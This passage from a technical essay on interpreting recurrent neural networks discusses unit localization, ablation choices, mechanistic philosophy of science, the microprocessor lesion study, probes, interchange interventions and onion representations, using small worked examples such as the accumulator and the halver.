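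Hintze and colleagues then used knockouts to test whether the networks relied on the units that the method had identified. At the step after the last informative input, they set groups of units to zero, starting with all 12 and then progressively smaller groups of the units ranked highest for one fact. In all three architectures and both tasks, accuracy fell more on that fact than on the other two. Accuracy on the other two also fell, because the same unit often relays several facts.

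Hintze and colleagues illustrate how one unit could encode two features, using a unit that takes the values −1.0, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. The sign could stand for dark or bright, and the distance from zero for small or large. The earlier study by Hintze and Adami sorted each unit's values into two clusters before measuring information. If these four values were equally common, the clusters would separate negative from positive, so the measurement would capture brightness but miss size.

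In another, less convincing check, Hintze and colleagues plotted the hidden states of one plain network in two dimensions and reported that the clusters for different remembered facts became clearer as they removed the units that relayed least. They measured cluster quality with three scores, but the caption gives the wrong direction for two of them. By the standard definitions, a lower Davies–Bouldin score and a higher Calinski–Harabasz score mean better separation. Unless they inverted the scores before plotting, only one of the three supports the claim as stated.

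### Information that moves

In LSTMs and GRUs, the information about each fact settled in particular units about three steps after it arrived, but in plain networks trained on a fixed delay it kept moving from unit to unit. It moved much less in plain networks trained on random delays, which behaved more like LSTMs and GRUs. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the movement reflects difficulty preserving information over long sequences and probably contributes to plain networks' weaker performance on such tasks.

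The register shows that information can move between units without being lost. It passes each input along its four units, moving it at every step, and loses none of the information for four steps. A measure of how closely the information's location at one step resembles its location at the next would still give this network a very low score throughout. The plain networks in the study also retained information over the delay they were trained on, since all of them had reached 98 percent accuracy.

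The register also suggests why the training regime matters. A readout that uses only the fourth unit would give the right answer only after exactly three empty steps. That is enough if the network always answers after the same delay, so training does not push the network to stop moving the information. With random delays, a single readout must give the right answer at several different steps. Keeping the information in one place is a simple way to achieve this, but not the only one. The register's own readout adds all four units, so it gives the right answer after zero to three empty steps even though the information keeps moving.

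Showing that a network has poor memory would require showing that accuracy, or the total information across all units, declines as the delay grows. The location of the information isn't evidence of poor memory.

### Bits that two units share

Some ways of storing a single bit make it hard to say which unit is responsible. Suppose that two units each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and that the network stores the bit as their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the units differ and 0 if they match. Each unit alone carries 0 bits of information about the stored bit, but the pair carries 1, so a search for individually selective units would miss both.

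Now suppose the network copies the bit into both units. Each unit alone carries 1 bit, and the pair also carries only 1 bit, so reading the second unit after the first adds no information.

The relay information of a single unit is the information that unit adds to what all the other units carry. Each unit in the exclusive-or network relays 1 bit, and each unit in the copy network relays 0. The scores sum to 2 bits in the first network and 0 in the second, though each network stores exactly 1 bit. Scores for single units therefore can't be read as shares of a total.

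These cases also cause trouble for the greedy search, as Hintze and Adami acknowledge. With two copies, removing either one has no effect, and whichever one remains then seems indispensable. They call a set like the exclusive-or pair "encrypted", because removing any member destroys all the information. The last member removed then seems to contribute nothing, so they credit each unit with the total loss up to and including its own removal.

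Both descriptions refer to what the remaining units carry by themselves. The formula instead conditions on the removed units, which reverses the two results. The second half of the exclusive-or still supplies the whole bit when the first half is known, while the second copy supplies nothing when the first is known. The algorithm as Hintze and Adami print it mixes the two approaches, because it conditions each trial removal on the units removed in earlier rounds but not on the unit being tried. Whether the calculation conditions on the removed units can change how units are ranked in a network with many copies or encrypted sets.

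Hintze and Adami found that many of the units that relayed information in their ordinary digit network were not essential. They took this as a sign of redundancy, though they didn't expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks. Lakretz and colleagues found ten short-range number units in a recurrent network, which also suggests redundancy. It therefore seems safer to treat a ranking of units as a list of candidates and then ablate them in groups.

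### What ablation puts in a unit's place

Removing a unit from a running network means putting some value in its place. The usual choice is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. A unit might only ever take values between 0.6 and 0.9, so setting it to zero would give the rest of the network an input it has never received before. If the output then goes wrong, the cause may be that unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the unit's information.

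Researchers who study transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have developed several alternatives. Mean ablation replaces the unit's value with its average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the value the unit took on a different input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both methods keep the network closer to its usual activity and delete only the information that varies between inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the unit's value with the constant that harms the network's performance least, which researchers can find by gradient descent. Any damage that remains can't be due to a badly chosen constant.

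Three small networks show how much the choice can matter. Each has two units and stores one bit, which is 0 or 1 equally often. In the first, one unit holds the bit and the other always holds 1. In the second, both units hold copies of the bit. These two networks answer yes if the sum of their units is above 1.75. The third stores the bit as the exclusive-or of its two units, a and b, and answers yes if a + b − 2ab is above 0.5. All three are always right when intact. The table shows what each unit carries and how accurate each network is after ablation.

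| Ablated unit | Bits carried alone | Bits added to the other unit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only holder of the bit | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A unit that always holds 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One of two copies | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| One half of an exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Setting the unit to zero reduces accuracy to chance in all four cases, even though the constant unit carries no information. The network fails without the constant unit only because the readout depends on its contribution to the sum, as any of the other methods shows. For the copies, only the optimal constant, 1, shows that the second unit is enough. Resampling gives the ablated unit a value it often takes, but half the time that value contradicts the other copy, which never happens in the intact network.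 No ablation in the table distinguishes a unit that alone holds the bit from one that holds half of an exclusive-or, so telling them apart requires the information measures.

Setting a unit to zero can leave a network in a state it could have reached by itself. In the register, for example, a unit holds zero after an empty input. In a recurrent network, the effect also depends on timing. Setting the register's first unit to zero once, before the answer, removes only the latest input. Holding it at zero throughout removes every input as it enters, so the total is always 0. Holding the fourth unit at zero throughout removes only the oldest of the four inputs. The first unit would therefore seem far more important than the fourth, although both only store a value for one step.

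Lakretz and colleagues ablated units by fixing them at zero. In their description, the singular unit stores a large negative value after a singular subject. After a plural subject, its input gate stays mostly closed, so it should store little. Zero is therefore close to its value in a plural sentence, which fits the finding that ablating it harmed accuracy only on singular sentences. But the plural unit should also be close to zero in a singular sentence, so the ablation leaves both units near zero between subject and verb. The intact network should rarely produce this combination, and accuracy on "the boy near the cars greets" fell to about chance. A sharper test would give both units the values they take in a plural sentence. If they carry the subject's number, the network should then choose "greet".

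## Why finding the units does not yet explain the computation

Even if giving both number units their plural values made the network choose "greet", this would leave open how the network makes verbs agree with their subjects. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a computation over time must include how earlier states and inputs yield later states and outputs.
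2. A list of the responsible units doesn't include this.
3. So the list isn't the explanation, although it may be part of one.

Someone can reject premise 1 if they want something other than an explanation of the computation, which is reasonable for many users. Premise 2 is harder to judge from published studies, because the experiments that identify units usually reveal other things about them too. Networks with a single unit avoid this problem because there is nothing to locate, so anything still unexplained must be something other than where the units are.

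### One unit, two computations

The accumulator has only one unit. So does another network, the halver, which also answers yes when its value is above 0 but keeps only half of the old value at each step:

accumulator: h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t  
halver: h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t

The accumulator and the halver both start at 0 and read inputs of −1, 0 or +1. The sign of the accumulator's state is the sign of the sum of the inputs. The sign of the halver's state is the sign of the last nonzero input, because its state always stays between −2 and 2. If the state is in that range at one step, half of it is smaller than 1 in size, so adding an input of at most 1 in size keeps it in the range. Any +1 or −1 therefore outweighs what is left of the old state, and an input of 0 halves the state without changing its sign.

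| Step | Input | Accumulator | Halver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.25 |

After (+1, +1, −1), the accumulator outputs yes and the halver outputs no, but the tests for which units are responsible give the same result for both. In each network, the unit tracks what the network outputs, carries all the information that reaches the output, and is necessary, since fixing it at zero makes the network output no for every sequence. A ranking of units correctly lists that one unit for each network. The outputs don't distinguish the networks well either, since they match on 22 of the 27 sequences of three inputs.

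Setting the unit to zero after the second input can't distinguish the accumulator from the halver, because both hold −1 after the third. They differ only in how much of the old value they keep, and half of zero is still zero. If an experimenter instead sets the unit to 1.5 and then gives the input −1, the accumulator holds 0.5 and the halver holds −0.25, so their answers differ. This intervention works because it tests how the old state contributes to the new one, not just where the state is stored.

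The list of units is not enough on its own, but it can be read together with the weights, and here a single weight, 1 or 0.5, determines what the network computes. Even with the weight, it took an argument about the unit's range to get from "keeps half" to "last nonzero input", and that argument fails for slightly different weights. If the unit keeps 60 percent of its old value, its sign still matches the last nonzero input on all 39 sequences of up to three inputs. But (+1, +1, +1, −1) takes the unit through 1, 1.6 and 1.96 to 0.176, so the network answers yes although the last input was −1. Among the 81 sequences of four inputs, the description is wrong about two, this one and the same sequence with its signs flipped.

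In general, a unit that keeps a fraction a of its value can get arbitrarily close to 1/(1 − a), so almost a/(1 − a) can remain when the next input arrives. When a is between one half and 1, this limit is more than 1. The network then computes a weighted vote in which recent inputs count for more, and a long enough run of +1s can outweigh a single −1.

### Parts, activities and missing arrows

Philosophers of science have studied the same gap in biology. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies that life scientists use to find mechanisms: decomposition, which distinguishes a system's functional and structural components, and localization, which assigns particular functions to particular structures. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel explains that decomposition involves finding the smaller tasks that together accomplish what the system does. Scientists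 often begin more simply, by assigning a whole activity to a single part, which he and Richardson call direct localization. His example is Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain.

Calling unit 776 "the plural unit" and ranking units by the information they relay about a fact are both examples of direct localization. Both assign the whole task of remembering to certain units without first dividing it into smaller tasks, such as storing, protecting and retrieving the fact.

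Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing conditions. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. In a diagram of a mechanism that reads A → B → C, the explanatory content is in the arrows, which stand for activities. If nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. Activities also have an order, a rate and a duration. A list of units gives only the letters, which would be the same for the accumulator and the halver.

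Machamer and colleagues call a description with gaps of this kind a mechanism sketch, and illustrate it with the history of protein synthesis. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that correctly showed where in the cell proteins form and where the energy comes from, but it had no step that put the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. The next year James Watson proposed that RNA did this with holes of different shapes, each fitting a particular amino acid. But the RNA at the site of synthesis turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA differed greatly, so it was unlikely to have the different holes that different proteins would need. The order comes from messenger RNA, and the site only brings it together with the molecules that deliver the amino acids.

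Zamecnik correctly identified where proteins are made but had no activity to explain the order of their amino acids. Watson proposed such an activity, but it was wrong. Machamer and colleagues accept that an incorrect mechanism can still make a phenomenon intelligible by showing how something might produce it. So it isn't enough to propose an activity for an arrow in a diagram, because someone also has to test whether the proposal is correct.

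Machamer and colleagues also object to describing mechanisms only through inputs, outputs and changes of state. Their objection can apply even to recurrent networks, whose whole operation consists of changes of state, because one can still separate a change from what produces it. For example, "the state went from 1.5 to −0.25" records a change, while "the unit keeps half its value and adds the input" identifies the activity that produced it. They let explanations in each field stop at activities that its researchers consider unproblematic, and for a network, addition and multiplication seem a sensible place to stop. They developed their account for molecular biology and neurobiology, though, and left open whether it fits other subjects.

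There is a separate debate about what makes something part of a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* presents Craver's view that a component must be part of the whole and that the two must be mutually manipulable, meaning that intervening on the component can change what the whole does, and intervening on the whole can change the component. This would rule out the unit in the ablation examples that always holds 1. Setting that unit to zero ruins the network's answers, but changing the bit the network stores leaves the unit at 1.

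Critics object that the test seems to require manipulating a whole independently of its parts, which nobody can do. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini consider this criticism decisive, while *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) argues that the critics have overlooked a distinction. Even if the test is sound, it only determines which parts belong to a mechanism, and the accumulator's unit and the halver's unit both pass it.

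### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried localization on a complicated system whose mechanism engineers already know, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip, reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

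| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game reached its first frame | 1,560 |
| Two of the three games failed | 200 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| All three games still worked | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors that each stopped only one game when disabled form simple circuits, such as adders, and none is specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Selectivity was just as misleading. A few transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the most recent pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording present had no direct role in setting it.

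Unlike a map of damage, the known explanation of the chip describes the steps it carries out. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes values in its registers (small internal stores) or exchanges data with the outside. Engineers also know how each module's outputs depend on its inputs. Jonas and Kording conclude that localization, at any scale, is only a very early step towards this kind of understanding.

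Under one demanding standard, someone understands a part of a system if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to build a replacement. Someone could build a replacement for the halver's unit from the rule "keep half the old value and add the input", but not from knowing only that the unit is responsible for the answer.

Jonas and Kording's experiment is an unusually hard case for lesions. A processor is a general-purpose machine, and it runs different games from different programs in memory. A trained recurrent network's procedure is in its weights, so damaging the network might be more informative. Forcing a transistor on also has the same weakness as setting a unit to zero, because both insert an arbitrary value. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they had been able to make the chip repeat one operation.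 Lakretz and colleagues came closer to this by using sentences with conflicting nouns, which makes their results easier to interpret. But the accumulator and the halver each do only one thing, and we still can't tell what it is by ablation.

### Explanations of trained networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar ideas to neural networks. They require a mechanistic explanation to have four properties:

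- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network and not the larger software system around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable.

A list of responsible units can meet three of these requirements. It is about the network, the units it names exist, and an ablation could prove it wrong. It fails the causal-mechanistic requirement because it doesn't describe any steps in the computation.

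Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate values to match the network's as well, over a stated distribution of inputs. They define explanatory faithfulness layer by layer, and the natural equivalent for a recurrent network is to compare values at each time step.

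This is harder to apply than it sounds, even to the halver. A program that stores only the last nonzero input always gives the same answers as the halver, but its stored values match the halver's only in sign. On (+1, +1, −1), the program stores 1, 1 and −1, while the halver holds 1, 1.5 and −0.25. Whether the program counts as a faithful explanation depends on whether matching signs is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. Guarantees about a critical system may require more precision than monitoring or steering one.

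The choice of parts raises a similar problem. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that single neurons often have no clear function, so researchers look for more abstract or distributed components. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different aims may call for different decompositions.

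The counting network from the discussion of attribution, which counts +1s and −1s in separate units, shows why this is plausible. The difference and the sum of the two counts describe the network as accurately as the counts themselves. The difference changes by exactly the current input, like the accumulator's value, and the sum never affects the answer, so the difference explains the network's answers more simply. But if no unit can go above 10, predicting when the network will fail requires the two separate counts.

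Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist, arguing that a network has a unique ideal explanation given by its internal structure. But they also accept that how much detail to include depends on the user's aims, which narrows the practical difference. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, go further than either and argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both localization and decomposition. This claim matters most for dynamical accounts of memory.

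### What location is good for

Locating the units can save a lot of work. In one 650-unit layer of the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied, there are 422,500 possible influences of one unit on another at the next step, counting each unit's influence on itself. Only 1,300 of these lead to the two number units, which made it practical to look for what controls them. The study's most mechanistic finding was that unit 1150 does.

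Knowing where the units are can also be useful without further explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, discusses knowledge editing based on localization, and steering and monitoring as further applications. Researchers used the sentiment neuron to classify reviews and to set the tone of new ones, and neither use required knowing how the network computed its value. Someone who needs only a working classifier can reasonably reject premise 1, because they aren't seeking an explanation of the computation.

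The risk is that someone will use a unit in cases the tests didn't cover. For example, an engineer might want an alarm that goes off when the inputs have been positive overall, and attach it to the only unit of a one-unit network. The accumulator and the halver behave identically on single inputs. On longer sequences, the accumulator's unit still triggers the alarm correctly, but the halver's unit triggers it after every +1, regardless of the earlier inputs.

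Knowing only where the unit is also limits how an engineer can edit the network. The engineer can erase everything that either network has read so far by setting the unit to zero, but to make the halver forget more slowly, the engineer has to know that it forgets by halving the unit's value.

### What an account over time has to state

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers who write about mechanisms have mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for something to be a mechanism, so their definitions don't provide a checklist for recurrent networks. But every recurrent network has the same general form, an update rule and a readout, and anything it does with past inputs must happen through these two functions. The items in the table come from combining this form with the requirements from the literature.

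| What to state | Accumulator | Halver |
|---|---|---|
| What the state stores | The sum of the inputs | The sign of the last nonzero input |
| In what form | The value of the only unit | The sign of the only unit's value |
| How the network writes it | The unit adds the input to its old value | A +1 or −1 outweighs what is left of the old value |
| How the network keeps it | An input of 0 leaves the value unchanged | An input of 0 halves the value but preserves its sign |
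| What changes it | Any later +1 or −1 | A later input of the opposite sign |
| How the readout uses it | Yes if the value is above 0 | Yes if the value is above 0 |
| For which inputs this holds | All sequences of −1, 0 and +1 | All sequences of −1, 0 and +1 |
| With what error | None in exact arithmetic | None in exact arithmetic |

The form of storage corresponds to the entities and properties in Machamer and colleagues' definition, and Williams and colleagues add that there may be more than one good way to pick these out. Machamer and colleagues and Ayonrinde and Jaburi both require a continuous series of activities. The need to state a scope also comes from them, since Machamer and colleagues expect a mechanism to work the same way under the same conditions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a particular distribution. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*,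 Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a theory of how networks learn should be explicit about where it stops applying. The need to state the error follows from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's point about precision.

The remaining requirements come from recurrence. An account has to state what the hidden state stores, because that state is the network's only record of earlier inputs. It also has to explain how the network writes, keeps, changes and reads out this content. Even a value that stays the same needs an explanation, because a plain recurrent unit recomputes its content at every step.

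The scope of an explanation has to cover the length of the sequence as well as the kind of input, because the network applies the same rule again and again. The halver's rule depends on a value that never quite reaches 2 in size, which is true only in exact arithmetic. With the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, twenty-five −1s at the start of a sequence bring the unit to exactly −2, because rounding removes the remaining difference. If a +1 comes next, the unit halves −2 to −1 and adds 1, which gives 0, so the halver answers no even though its last nonzero input was +1. Random inputs would almost never produce such a run, but anyone who wanted a guarantee would have to mention it.

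How long an error in a description lasts also depends on the network. Suppose a description gets the state wrong by 0.1 at one step and is exact from then on. The error stays at 0.1 in the accumulator however long the sequence is, but shrinks to about 0.003 within five steps in the halver. A description can also be nearly right at every step and badly wrong over a whole sequence. A unit that keeps 99 percent of its value looks much like an accumulator from one step to the next, but after 100 steps an input has only about 37 percent of its original weight. So the error has to be stated for whole runs of a given length, not just for a single step.

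Hintze and colleagues describe what trained networks store and where, but not how the networks write it. Lakretz and colleagues go further by showing how the network keeps the subject's number in unit 1150. A complete account would also explain what makes that unit switch on at the subject and off at the verb. Without that explanation, their account is a mechanism sketch in Machamer and colleagues' sense.

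## Information that is stored and information that is used

To explain how a network writes, keeps and reads out a piece of information, researchers first have to know that the hidden state contains it. They usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the hidden state. They run the network on many inputs, record its hidden states and label each with the quantity's value at that step. They then train the probe on some of these states and test it on the others, leaving the network unchanged.

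### What a successful probe shows

If a probe accurately predicts a quantity from states it wasn't trained on, those states contain information about the quantity in a form that a function of the probe's type can extract. But the network itself may never extract that information.

The register holds the last four inputs in four units. Its state contains the number of nonzero inputs, but the readout doesn't use that number. A probe can recover it by squaring each unit's value and adding the squares. This works for all 81 possible states, because −1 and +1 both have a square of 1. After (+1, −1, +1, 0), the register holds (0, 1, −1, 1) and the probe outputs 3. Replacing the neighbouring 1 and −1 with zeros changes the state to (0, 0, 0, 1) and lowers the probe's output to 1, but the inputs still sum to 1 and the network's answer is still yes. Replacing any other pair of +1 and −1 with zeros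 also leaves the answer unchanged, because the two cancel in the sum.

If the sequence continues, the replacement can change a later answer. After two more zeros, the original state gives yes and the altered one gives no, because the −1 drops out of the register one step before the 1 in front of it. The number of nonzero inputs does not cause this difference. The states (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) also differ in that number, but no continuation makes their answers differ. Changing one quantity in a hidden state usually changes others too, so an experimenter has to work out which of them caused the effect.

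The result also depends on the type of probe. A linear probe, which outputs a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, fails at this task. If the three input values are equally common, a unit's −1s raise the count as much as its +1s, so the best weight for every unit is zero. The probe then outputs the average, 8/3, for every state, which rounds to 3 and is right for 32 of the 81 states. A very flexible probe succeeds too easily. The register's state contains its last four inputs unchanged, so such a probe could learn any function of them, including whether they read the same backwards.

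### Diagnostic classifiers

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to test which of two procedures a network follows. They trained GRUs with 15 units to work out bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), reading one symbol at a time. A recursive procedure would calculate each bracket separately and store unfinished results. A cumulative procedure would keep a running answer for the whole expression and track whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3, the recursive procedure holds −1 (2 − 3) and the cumulative one holds 6 (5 − 2 + 3).

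Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to predict these intermediate values at every step. They used linear probes so that the probes would read out the values and not compute them. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any in the network's training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. The fit was poor for expressions that nest to the right, and the predicted values changed smoothly where the procedure's values jump and then stay constant. They concluded that the GRU roughly approximates the cumulative procedure.

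They took high probe accuracy as a sign that the network computes the information, but the register shows that this doesn't follow. Their evidence is better than that from most probes, because a whole series of intermediate values is harder to match by accident than a single fact. It still doesn't show that the GRU's answers depend on the values the probe reads.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, both probed and altered the state of a language model to study subject–verb agreement. The model had two layers of 650 LSTM units, the same size as the one in which Lakretz and colleagues found number units. Probes on the second layer's memory cells identified the verb's number with an average accuracy of 91 percent in sentences where the model assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the wrong one, and 65 percent where it did the reverse.

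They also trained a separate probe for each time step and tested it on all the others. Probes trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, but those trained between the subject and the verb worked fairly well on one another's steps. The model therefore seems to change how it stores the number soon after the subject. Someone who used only the probe from the subject might have concluded that the model no longer stored the number.

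In sentences that the model got wrong, the grammatical number was already harder to read at the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the model there, used the probes to predict the number, and calculated which small change to the state would bring the prediction closer to the correct one. After they made the change and let the model continue, it preferred the right verb in 85.4 percent of the 41 natural sentences, up from 78.1, and in 75.6 percent of the 369 nonsense variants, up from 70.7. These gains amount to about 3 and 18 sentences. The result is evidence that the information the probes detect influences the choice of verb, but the model didn't become better at grammar, because the experimenters supplied the correct answer. A stricter test would also push states towards the wrong number and check that the model then chooses the wrong verb.

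A network can also hold the right information and fail to use it. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied an LSTM that had to recover the suffixes of Basque words. Even when the LSTM predicted the wrong suffix, probes could largely extract the information needed for the right one. But these probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves.

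### Interchange interventions

Probes remain a common first step with larger recurrent models, such as a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. To test whether a network uses what a probe finds, researchers need an intervention with a definite predicted result. An interchange intervention starts from an algorithm that the network might implement and a guess about which part of the hidden state holds one of the algorithm's variables. It has five steps:

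1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, up to a chosen time step.
2. Copy the part of the state that is thought to hold the variable from the source run into the base run, and leave the rest of the base state alone.
3. Let the base run continue and record the output.
4. Do the same in the algorithm, by giving the variable the value it had in the source run, and work out the output.
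5. Check whether the two outputs match, and repeat with many other pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the algorithm and the network give matching outputs after corresponding interventions. If every intervention on the algorithm has an effect that matches that of the corresponding intervention on the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

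Copying the hidden state of a recurrent network from a source run into a base run is informative only if part of the state is copied. The state is the network's only record of earlier inputs, so copying all of it gives the same result as running the network on the start of the source input followed by the rest of the base input, which requires no intervention.

The counting network counts +1s in one unit and −1s in another, and subtracts the second count from the first. The first unit does not hold the running sum of the inputs, although a probe would seem to suggest that it does, because for random inputs the unit's value has a correlation of 0.87 with the sum. Copying the unit's value from one run into another shows the difference. The base input (+1, −1, −1, −1) gives counts of 1 and 3, and the source input (+1, +1, 0, 0) gives counts of 2 and 0. Copying the first unit from the source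 run into the base run gives counts of 2 and 3, so the network answers no. If the unit held the sum, the sum would now be 2 and the network should answer yes.

The network does hold the sum, as the difference between its two units. To copy only the sum, we have to describe the state by the difference and the total of the counts. The base has a difference of −2 and a total of 4, and the source has a difference of 2. Copying the difference and keeping the total gives counts of 3 and 1, and the network answers yes, as the running-sum algorithm predicts. The network's answer also matches the algorithm's prediction for every other pair of inputs.

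In general, an alignment map φ re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates, and the intervention swaps some of these:

h_new = φ⁻¹(copied coordinates from φ(h_source), all others from φ(h_base))

For the counting network, φ turns the two counts into their difference and total. With trained networks, nobody knows φ in advance, so researchers often find one with distributed alignment search. This method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts φ by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, then measures the accuracy on new pairs. The original version requires φ to be a rotation of the state.

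A swap can also produce a state that no input would produce. Copying a difference of 1 into a state with counts of 1 and 1 gives counts of 1.5 and 0.5. The counting network still gives the correct output because it only adds and subtracts, but a trained network might not.

### Number variables

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for counts in GRUs and LSTMs. Each network read 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token, then had to produce one response token for each demonstration token, followed by an end token. They analysed networks that had reached over 99 percent accuracy, most of which had 128 units.

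They compared the networks with two programs. The up-down program keeps a single count, which goes up with each demonstration and down with each response, and stops when the count reaches zero. The up-up program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal. Both also record the phase (whether the responses have begun). A swap succeeded only if all of the network's remaining tokens were correct according to the program. The table gives the GRUs' interchange intervention accuracy in percent for two versions of the task, one with different tokens for demonstrations and responses and one with the same token for both.

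| Program and variable | Different tokens, rotation | Different tokens, linear map | Same token, rotation | Same token, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-down: count | 94.6 | 99.1 | 37.0 | 99.1 |
| Up-down: phase | 93.7 | 98.8 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Up-up: demonstration count | 48.1 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 97.4 |
| Up-up: response count | 41.7 | 92.2 | 40.2 | 98.1 |

When the tokens differed and the map was a rotation, the up-down program fit much better than the up-up program. This is good evidence that these GRUs keep one count and use it to decide when to stop. The count is spread over many units. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely, but copying both gave an accuracy of only 39.9 percent, and the errors showed no pattern such as being off by one.

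The count is also less exact than a variable in a computer program. Swaps became gradually less accurate as the numbers grew and as the copied count got further from the original. Grant and colleagues therefore call these variables "symbol-like". They found no such running count in two-layer transformers trained on the task. When they replaced a transformer's latest internal state with one from another sequence, it continued as if nothing had changed in 96.4 percent of cases, because it recomputes the answer from the earlier tokens at every step.

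Grant and colleagues accept that a high score with a linear map is less informative than one with a rotation about which program the network follows. A rotation keeps the directions for different variables at right angles to each other, but a general linear map doesn't have to. With this extra freedom, both programs fitted both kinds of GRU with more than 90 percent accuracy. The up-down count equals the demonstration count minus the response count, so a map that finds one program's variables can largely construct the other's.

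Even with linear maps, some programs fit better than others. A program that changes the size of its counting steps reached 72.2 percent on the GRUs trained with different tokens and 89.4 percent on those trained with the same token. A plot of the states of one same-token GRU resembled neither the up-down nor the up-up program. Its state moved in the same direction in both phases, and its speed in the response phase depended on the count. So the 99.1 percent in the last column shows that an experimenter can recover an up-down count from the states of the same-token GRUs and control their behaviour by changing it, but not that these GRUs count up and then down.

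### Positions stored by size

Rotations and linear maps can find a variable only if that variable has its own directions in the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small GRUs that store information differently. They trained GRUs of six sizes to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 kinds, and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, each network received its previous output as its next input.

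The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own subspace, meaning its own set of directions, and then that each pair of neighbouring tokens does. Both guesses failed for the smallest networks. The researchers then noticed that all the update gates in a small network closed gradually as it processed the sequence, so each token might enter the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

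A single unit can store a sequence in this way. Let the token *a* count as +1 and *b* as −1, with each token weighted 0.4 times as much as the one before it. The sequence *a, b, b* is then stored as 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. This is positive, so the network outputs *a*. It then receives *a* as input and subtracts 1, leaving −0.56, so it outputs *b*. Removing that *b* adds 0.4, leaving −0.16, so it outputs *b* again. In exact arithmetic this works for sequences of any length, because the later tokens never add up to more than two-thirds of the current one. Since there is only one unit, no direction belongs to the second token alone. The best single threshold on the unit's value identifies the second token in only 6 of the 8 possible sequences of three.

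Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer to reach the next. To test for it, they learned a vector e for each token and a scale s for each position. They then replaced token A with token B at position j by changing the state:

h_new = h + s_j · (e_B − e_A)

The table shows how often the network then produced the altered sequence, in percent.

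| Units | Accuracy without intervention | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
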